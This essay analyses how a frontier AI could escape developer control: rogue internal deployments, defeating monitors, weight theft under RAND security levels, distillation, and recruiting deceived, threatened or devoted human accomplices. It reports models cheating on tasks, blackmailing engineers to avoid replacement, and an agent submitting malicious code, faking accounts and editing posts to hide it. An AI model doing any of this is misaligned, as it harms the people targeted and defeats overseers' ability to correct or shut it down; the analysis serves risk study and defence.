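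An AI trying to get computing power has an easier target in the company it already works inside, which owns a great deal of it, than on the open internet. METR examined this possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding: agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down.

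Wiblin explains the argument in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Agents had the means to start small, since they could take about as much computing power as the employee they worked for could, and hide this from a casual check. At Anthropic, that was enough to run roughly one copy of a leading model. The agents were much worse at everything that would have to follow. When METR's tester inside Anthropic drew up 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, the best internal models could barely tell the two kinds apart. Leike's hypothetical escaped model earns just enough to pay its cloud bills, but real models didn't look ready to support themselves. Given four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in four runs.

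In the misbehavior METR found, agents were trying to finish their tasks or appear to have finished them. Training rewards agents for appearing to finish, and on hard tasks they often cheat. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one difficult programming problem. In another case, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular model through an account that had run out of credit, so it found a free model online and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power mid-task could take more for the same reason. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

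This kind of motive somewhat supports Shlegeris's view that internal copies matter more than self-exfiltration, because extra computing power helps an agent finish its work, while a copy of its weights on an outside server usually does not.

The opportunity came from incomplete monitoring and from the permissions that agents borrow from employees. METR's tester, playing the part of an AI, could defeat Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes, as they would cover much of a model's written reasoning. He estimated that a Claude model acting against the company would be caught within days, or weeks at most, because it would need to take many actions to achieve anything. The Hugging Face break-in fits this estimate fairly well, since OpenAI took days to notice it but then quickly stopped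 the main model.

METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", so its findings from early 2026 may not have held for long. It planned to repeat the exercise later in the year with any company willing to take part, but no second report on the four companies had appeared by early December. Its later work on Anthropic alone is a poor substitute. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

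### The second signature

A rogue deployment inside a company can use the model as the company already runs it. Taking the weights out is harder. According to Wiblin, Anthropic and OpenAI require two users to approve access to the weights, so an agent with one employee's permissions would still need to convince somebody else. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

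Anthropic does not rest its case mainly on such barriers. Its Mythos Preview report grades how much each consideration contributes to its confidence that a given kind of misbehaviour will not lead to serious harm:

| Consideration | Self-exfiltration | Lasting rogue deployment inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model is probably not inclined to do it | Moderate | Weak |
| Serious harm would probably not follow | Moderate | Moderate, because the model is probably not inclined to use the deployment for harm |
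| Monitoring of the model's internal use | Weak | Weak |
| Other safeguards | Weak, including security on the weights | Weak, consisting of checks on computing use |

"Weak" here means that the security adds little to the argument, not that Anthropic considers it poor. Still, every measure in the table that would physically stop the model is rated "weak" or lower. The company relies more on the model not trying to escape and on an escaped copy being unable to do much. The lower grade for inclination in the right-hand column also agrees with METR's finding about motive.

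On the public evidence, a small open-weight model can spread without accomplices if it finds badly protected machines with the right hardware. No published test shows a leading closed model getting its weights past its developer's real defences. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the two-person rule means that a model would probably need help from at least one person, who might not know they were helping. A human thief faces the same rule, but may be an insider who already counts as one of the two people.

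## Theft of weights by insiders, criminals and states

Most people who might steal a model's weights want to use the model without paying for its training or being bound by the developer's restrictions, and have no interest in setting it free.

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the large cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited estimates that GPT-4 had cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 cost to train. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the layout of its network, but RAND considered this harder to protect than the weights. An engineer can memorise it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

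A stolen copy also runs without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and a thief can cheaply train away its refusals. But the same is true of open-weight models, which anyone can download, so theft makes sense mainly if the stolen model is clearly better than those.

Selling access to a stolen model would rarely be profitable. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for models the developer has not yet released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that these internal models, rather than public ones, are the real risk for the United States, partly because China could use them to strengthen its military. The most likely buyers or sponsors of a theft are therefore those who want to use the model themselves,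 such as intelligence services and rival developers.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND wanted companies and governments to have a common way of discussing how well a developer protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from leading AI companies. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories:

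- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, meaning espionage through people

RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence of successful real-world use, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. It also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector would be for five grades of attacker, which RAND defines by the resources behind a single operation. RAND defines each security level by the grade of attacker it should stop.

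| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
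| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND expects a system at any of its first four security levels (SL1 to SL4) to stop the kind of attacker that level is designed for in most cases. It says only that a system at SL5 could plausibly do so.

The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The budgets may also be out of date, because RAND set them in 2024, when AI agents could do much less of a hacker's work. Nevo, the study's lead author, has since warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. An operation that needed ten experienced people in 2024 may now need fewer.

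Model weights are such large files that a company has a good chance of noticing or blocking their transfer. Most staff who work with a model never need to read the whole file. RAND suggested giving these staff interfaces that let them use the weights but not copy them. Commercial use makes protection harder because customers expect the model to always be online, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines that run it.

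### Protection in 2026

Anthropic acknowledges that it could not reliably stop a determined state from stealing its model weights, and says that no other frontier developer could either. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic designed its current protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that can combine previously unknown software flaws. This seems to fall a little short of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders as well as crime syndicates.

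Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, when it released Claude Opus 4, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone compromised by a state, according to its safety policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company would still try to stop excluded attackers, but it doesn't claim that it would succeed.

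Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises to adopt alone. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a developer's models can either replace the scarce experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this level unless its competitors do the same. It does promise to maintain its existing protections and to carry out "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers.

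In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI research, based on expected rather than observed progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer in this position have security of about SL4, which includes stopping ordinary state operations. In August, it did not claim that it could stop such operations.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but the level of protection now depends partly on what competitors do.

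Outsiders can't easily judge the protections Anthropic does have. The August report lists ten, including limits on outgoing data and the two-person rule for access to weights. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. It expects protecting the weights to get harder as it rents computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others, and as attackers' AI tools improve faster than its defences.

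Work on SL5 is at an early stage. In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wanted to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The task force now has more than 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which also mentions predictions that AI could approach human-level general intelligence in one to three years. If those predictions are right, developers may have such models before they can protect them. The first version of the task force's standard therefore concentrates on what takes longest to arrange, such as secure buildings and suitable hardware.

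The US government has begun to take part. At a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the national standards agency, Thiergart presented the SL5 proposal and RAND's Jair Aguirre presented a standard for SL3. NIST has also published a first draft of its own security analysis for AI data centres, but according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it offers only basic recommendations. Developers' security teams want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development, multipliercg reports in *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

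Even if the weights were perfectly protected, thieves could still steal the techniques that make training more efficient. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An employee can give away a technique in a conversation, without moving any files. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues examined this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up to RAND's original report. They found 44 ways for such knowledge to leak and thought that the strongest protections would change how a company works. These include shielded buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and some might require the government's help.

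A rival that learned these techniques could train a comparable model sooner, but it would not have the original model. This kind of theft therefore spreads the ability to build dangerous AI without letting an existing AI escape.

### Known leaks and prosecutions

At least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked irreversibly by 2024, according to RAND. The first was Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and by early March someone had posted them online for anyone to download. The possible second was a Mistral model that appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

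Neither company could recall its model. Both have since chosen to publish far more capable ones, so these leaks now matter mostly as examples of how weights get out. Neither leak seems to have involved breaching a company's security. Mistral's leaker worked for an authorised customer, and many outside researchers already had LLaMA's weights before they leaked.

The best-known prosecution also concerns an insider, but he took documents rather than weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors showed that Ding had copied confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The documents described the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains and runs its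 models. They would help someone build such a data centre, but would not be enough to run a Google model. The case shows that an employee was able to keep taking large amounts of secret material from a leading AI company for about a year.

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The closest case on record involved unauthorised use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. This appears to be the incident in Anthropic's August report, in which contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to the company's models and could use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic found that nobody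 had reached the weights. It cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning of the incident, which it could not have done if they had taken the weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is good evidence that no leading closed model's weights are circulating openly. People noticed the LLaMA and Mistral leaks within days, because the leakers wanted others to have the files. The same lack of confirmation is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen weights, because a state would want to keep the theft secret. The victim may not notice, since copying leaves the original in place, or may notice and not disclose it.

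In a smaller breach in early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology. The company told its employees and board that April but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no links to a government. The press reported the breach the following year.

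In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, KQED pointed out that no law in force required public disclosure of such events. Silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had none. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Those incidents had outside victims who might have spoken up, but a weight theft is easier to keep quiet because the victim is the developer itself.

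### The distillation advisory

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs. The agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

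The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, but they say these campaigns are malicious and form the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

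Some of the dates are odd. Fable 5 was available to the public for only three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3 appeared on 16 July. That left Moonshot little time, though perhaps enough, since developers can add such data late in training. The agencies also say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or given the wrong period. These problems are a reason to treat the lists of models with caution, but they do not refute the general charge, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already made.

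The Chinese government replied the next day. The foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own work (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times). The ministry had responded similarly to earlier accusations about K3, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). None of the reported replies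 came from the six companies.

Many Americans call this theft. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, who attributes part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation". The label may be fair from the view of a company that is losing its lead. RAND's study also included "mimicry" of weights alongside theft and copying. But distillation does not let the original model escape, because the new model has its own weights, trained by its developer, and the old model's weights stay where they were. If Anthropic stopped every copy of Fable 5, K3 would keep running, but nobody could use it to bring Fable 5 back. K3 cannot be recalled because Moonshot published it, wherever its training data came from.

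A distilled model could still be dangerous. It may have much of the original's skill at hacking, for example, without its safeguards, and it may pick up some of the original's habits. But an AI trying to survive a shutdown would gain little if a rival company trained a model to imitate its answers.

If the agencies' accusations are right, the six companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were distilling. With the weights of Claude or GPT, they could have produced the same outputs on their own servers and would hardly have needed millions of exchanges through intermediaries. A Chinese intelligence service might still have obtained some weights and kept them to itself.

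Anthropic expects that stealing a model's weights will look more worthwhile as it closes the cheaper ways to copy the model's abilities. One of these is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the new model at risky tasks such as hacking. To prevent this, Anthropic shows users summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model paraphrase some of what Fable 5 writes between actions. It calls these measures "not yet highly robust".

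### From theft to loss of control

Theft of a model's weights could make its escape more likely, though the thief may keep firm control of the copy. The thief would lack the developer's monitoring systems, which were built for the model, and the staff who know how it tends to misbehave. If the thief retrains the model to stop it refusing requests, that could weaken other restraints as well. A model that would not have tried to escape from its developer might then try to escape from the thief.

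A secret programme would also lack outside scrutiny. METR was able to find gaps in Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic gave a METR tester access, and a government that denies having a model is unlikely to give outsiders such access. If the stolen copy behaves strangely, its operators cannot ask the developer whether it has seen the problem before.

Theft could make the developer less careful too. If a company or country learns that a rival has stolen its best model, it may cut back on testing to regain its lead. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a theft with this kind of effect. In the worst case that multipliercg describes, a state or company steals a model that can improve itself, gives it large amounts of computing power without adequate safety measures, and loses control of the resulting superintelligence.

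The main objection is that a state has strong reasons to guard what it has stolen. It may have spent years and up to a billion dollars on the operation, and if the copy spread, its rivals could get the same advantage for nothing. An uncontrolled AI would threaten the state itself. A state may also be better able than the developer to contain the model. It has no customers expecting constant access, so it can run the model on an isolated network. Intelligence agencies already use shielded buildings and vet their staff, measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought would disrupt an AI company.

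This is a good reply to the idea that a state thief would be careless, but a state that wants control could still fail to keep it. OpenAI had every reason to stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but failed to. Isolation would also limit what a state could do with a stolen model. A state that stole one for hacking would eventually have to connect it to other people's computers, and one that stole it for AI research would have to give it computing power and access to code. The more useful the copy became, the more its operators would be tempted to loosen the restrictions.

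Even a thief as careful as the developer would add to the danger, because there would now be two places where control could fail. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of losing control of its copy, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.05)² = 9.75%

The 5% figure is illustrative, and the two risks would not be independent, because both holders would be running nearly the same model with many of the same flaws. Isolation could make the risk added by the thief much smaller, but it would be zero only if the thief were perfectly safe.

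Other thieves can offer less security. A criminal group would probably have to rent hardware to run a large model, so the hardware's owner could shut the model down, but only if they knew it was running there. An insider who posted the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, would make the model available to anyone, careful or not.

Theft also leaves the developer unable to stop every copy itself if it later discovers a problem with the model. If it learns that the model has been deceiving its monitors, for example, it can stop its own copies that day, but it would have to persuade the thief to stop the stolen one. The thief may deny having the model, and may suspect that the warning is a trick to make them give it up.

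## People who might help an AI escape, and their reasons

Unlike thieves, who take a model's weights to use them, accomplices help the AI itself escape or avoid shutdown, and may have no use for a copy. Some would know what they were doing, while others would think they were fixing a server or answering a colleague.

### Seven motives

| Motive | Why the person helps | Does the person know they are helping an AI? |
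|---|---|---|
| Deceived | They think the act is harmless or authorised | No |
| Paid | They want the money | Sometimes; they may take the buyer for a human |
| Threatened | They fear exposure or harm | Sometimes; they may not know who is behind the threat |
| Personally attached | They love the AI or think of it as a friend | Yes |
| Convinced that the AI deserves freedom | They think its confinement is wrong | Yes |
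| Convinced that AI should succeed humanity | They think the future should belong to AI | Yes |
| Seeking power | They expect to control the copy or share in what it gains | Yes, but they may be wrong about who will end up in control |

One person can have several of these motives. A user who grows fond of a chatbot may come to believe it deserves freedom. If the chatbot lied to her about its suffering, she has also been deceived, even though she knows she is helping it. An insider who sells weights to a company or a foreign state is an ordinary thief unless the AI arranged the sale, in which case the insider is also helping it escape.

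A developer's security staff probably benefit most from knowing whether the accomplice realizes he is helping an AI escape. An engineer who would refuse if he understood the request can learn to check such requests first. Training won't stop one who has already decided to help, so the company has to rely on technical limits or an observant colleague.

### Four premises

The argument that an AI could escape through people has four premises:

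1. The AI can communicate with people.
2. Some of those people have the access it needs.
3. At least one person with access is willing to help, or helps without realising it.
4. Nobody stops the help in time.

To help an AI escape by copying its weights, a person must be willing to do it and have access to them. A closed model could have a hundred million devoted users and still have no such accomplice if none of them worked where the weights are stored. Those users could help in other ways, such as campaigning to keep the model running. The people who talk to a model all day and might also be able to reach its weights are mostly the developer's own staff.

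Even if all four premises hold, the AI may have gained only a file, and someone would still have to provide a server to run it.

### One willing person among many

The third premise can seem almost certain when many people have access. Suppose that *n* people do, that each would help with probability *q*, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so

P(at least one helps) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

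Nobody has measured *q*, so the table uses one in a thousand for illustration. Its last column is relevant to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people must approve access to the weights.

| People with access | At least one willing | At least two willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

With a thousand people, each 99.9% reliable, the chance of at least one helper is nearly two in three. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because one willing person might get an unsuspecting colleague to give the second approval.

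People would not decide independently, because colleagues talk to each other, read the same news and work with the same model. Suppose nobody at the company would help in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year, the company plans to delete a model that many of the staff believe is conscious, and each person has a 10% chance of becoming willing to help. Averaged over all the years, *q* is still one in a thousand. But the chance that at least one of a thousand people is willing in a given year falls to about 1%, because it can happen only in the year of the planned deletion.

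This shouldn't reassure the company much, since about a hundred people would be willing at once in that year. The two-person rule also becomes much weaker, because the chance that two given employees are both willing is one in ten thousand in this example, compared with one in a million if they decide independently.

Differences between people can raise the risk that someone will help an AI escape, even if the average willingness to help stays the same. Suppose that, of a thousand people with access, 999 would never help and one certainly would. The average chance of helping is one in a thousand, but the chance that somebody is willing is 100%. Average loyalty is therefore a poor guide to the danger, which may come almost entirely from one or two people the company can't identify. If the company limits access to ten of the thousand, chosen at random, the chance that the willing person keeps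 access is 1%.

When the risk is small, it is close to *n* × *q*, so reducing either number by the same factor lowers it by about the same amount. A company could cut the risk from 63% to 1% by limiting access to ten people instead of a thousand, or by making each of the thousand a hundred times less likely to help. Limiting access is more practical because permissions are easy to change and check. No interviewer can distinguish an employee who would help with probability one in a thousand from one whose probability is one in a hundred thousand, and either probability might change after a few months of working with the model.

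The formula also leaves out the risk an AI takes by asking. Suppose it approaches people one at a time, and each helps with probability *q* = 0.1% or reports the approach with probability *r* = 10%. If one report ends the attempt, the chance of finding a helper before someone reports it is at most

*q* / (*q* + *r*) = 0.001 / 0.101 ≈ 1%

however many people the AI can reach. This protection depends on people recognising a request as something to report, and a deceived person does not.

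### Deception in the UK test of July 2026

The most detailed public evidence about deception comes from a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that built RepliBench. Its staff gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. They ran it 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving the agents connected to the internet and the developers' hacking classifiers switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

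In the worst case described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a public software project. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's human maintainer into approving the change. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

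Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it was trying to finish its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. The case shows that a model may try to recruit people by deception on its own initiative, but it isn't evidence that a model would do this to escape.

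Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as fictional characters in the exercise, which might have excused the attack. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it kept attacking in every trial they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

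The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Every clearly invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model carry on. They think the underlying motive was probably to complete the task, but that this is hard to establish.

They also built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% of runs or fewer. This may not mean they are better behaved, because the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

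When Mythos 5 held back in these scenarios, it usually cited practical obstacles. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that holds back only because of practical obstacles could well become more dangerous as it gets better at overcoming them.

The fourth premise, that nobody stops the help in time, very nearly held. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. Staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that missing monitoring was "the common failure" in the summer's incidents at AISI and several AI companies. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin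 was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The maintainer who refused was also unusually well placed to do so, because maintainers routinely review code from strangers. In the Hugging Face attack the same month, dataset owners granted a few of the agents' requests for access to private datasets. An engineer who gets a plausible request from an AI assistant he uses every day may be more like those owners than like the maintainer.

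### Threats and payment

After Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in a staged test to avoid being replaced, Anthropic ran similar experiments on 16 models from several developers and found blackmail rates of up to 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

As in the first test, the researchers deliberately left the models no ethical way to reach their goals, according to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had just been playing a part in an obvious fiction, we would expect the opposite pattern, though a model's statements about what it believes are weak evidence.

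The experiments tested only the model's behavior. The engineer was fictional, so the results don't show whether a real one would have given in, told his manager or shut the model down sooner. A threatened employee can end the attempt by reporting it, and a developer can make reporting easier by promising not to punish staff for anything their reports reveal.

In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside tests, but in research from summer 2026 it cites a real case as a warning sign. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published an article attacking him personally to coerce him into accepting it. The agent's survival was not at stake. But in this case and the UK one, the target was someone whose approval the agent needed. An engineer who can approve access to weights is in the same position.

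There is less public evidence about paid accomplices. Insiders at AI companies have taken secrets for their own gain, so personal gain evidently tempts some people with access, but no AI is known to have paid an accomplice. Models can already send cryptocurrency payments, but earning the money is harder, as Claude Opus 4.7's failure in METR's test suggests. A human backer could supply the money but would probably expect to control the escaped copy.

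### Attachment and moral conviction

Blake Lemoine is the best-known employee to have taken a model's side. As an engineer at Google, he tested a language model called LaMDA for discriminatory output and became convinced that it was a person. Google's managers rejected his evidence. In June 2022, he took his case to the Washington Post and published an edited transcript of conversations with the model. He also told reporters that he had invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA at the model's request. Google had already put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues about LaMDA: "Please take care of it well in my absence." Google dismissed him in July.

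Lemoine worked at a leading AI company, believed that its model deserved rights, and broke company rules on the model's behalf. But as far as is publicly known, he gave outsiders only words and documents, and he asked for LaMDA's consent to be respected rather than for its release. His case supports the claim that moral conviction can outweigh loyalty to an employer. We can't infer from it how many employees would go further, or whether he could have accessed the weights.

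The "Free Sydney" campaign followed in February 2023. Microsoft had launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and users discovered that its internal name was Sydney. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to be free. Within days, Microsoft sharply limited the length of conversations, and some users protested online that the company had silenced or damaged Sydney. Many of them may have been joking. They needed no access to Microsoft's systems to take part, and asking the company to lift restrictions is far less drastic than copying the model. The campaign is relevant here mainly because people took up the chatbot's cause within days of first using it.

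*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay by Adele Lopez, describes a more organised pattern. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found users who believed they had "awakened" a persona, a lasting character with its own name and interests, usually in ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The pattern became much more common around April 2025. Many of these users then posted manifestos written largely by the AI, campaigned for AI rights, and spread texts meant to bring out similar personas for other people. Some, often at the AI's suggestion, saved descriptions of a persona so that it could continue on another company's model.

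Lopez found that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made this more likely, but that it also happened to "successful developers". Most cases did not involve psychosis. The essay is one observer's reading of public posts. It gives no counts, and it cannot show how the people affected compare with the far larger number of users who never post. It is also hard to tell from the outside how much the AI led users and how much it reflected what they wanted.

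These users copied text describing a persona, which another model can act out. The original model's weights stayed where they were, so this was not exfiltration, even if some of the users believed they were rescuing someone. But they worked to keep an AI character going, sometimes after the AI suggested it, and the third premise requires this kind of willingness. Most of them presumably lacked the access that the second premise requires.

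Lopez's comparison with parasites is contentious. A reader's comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that the users may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, which would make their help "misguided altruism". A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, asks what the comparison would predict. The disagreement matters for prevention because a developer can try to train the behaviour out of the model if the AI is exploiting vulnerable users, but users acting on a sincere moral view may hold it however the model behaves, and some can defend it at length. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* opposes research into corrigibility, meaning AI that accepts correction and shutdown, because developers would use it to make AI more "slavelike". That is one person's opinion, and holding it is very different from breaking into a data centre.

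As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of someone smuggling out a frontier model's weights for the model's sake. This is only somewhat reassuring, because few people have ever had access to such weights, so there might be no case yet even if a fairly large share of them were willing. A helper who made a copy and kept quiet about it might also never be discovered.

### What persuasion experiments measure

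Lemoine and the users Lopez describes may have persuaded themselves. Experiments can test how well a model changes people's minds when it tries to. One of the largest, which AISI published in *Science* in December 2025, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models and compared their opinions before and after. The models shifted opinions, and part of the effect remained a month later. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

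These are real effects on ordinary people, but they are poor estimates of *q*. A participant risks nothing by telling a researcher that they now agree a little more with a policy, whereas an engineer who copies weights risks prison. The participants also had no employer, colleagues or security training to counter the persuasion. On the other hand, the conversations were short, and an employee may work with the same model for months.

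Average effects are also a poor guide to this risk, because an escape would depend on the most persuadable person with access. A study can find a modest average effect without revealing whether one participant in a thousand would do something drastic. Leike's proposal to test whether models can persuade their developer's own engineers addresses the risk more directly. But even that test would probably miss the rare person who is willing to help, or someone who becomes willing only when a model she cares about is about to be deleted.

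### Succession and power

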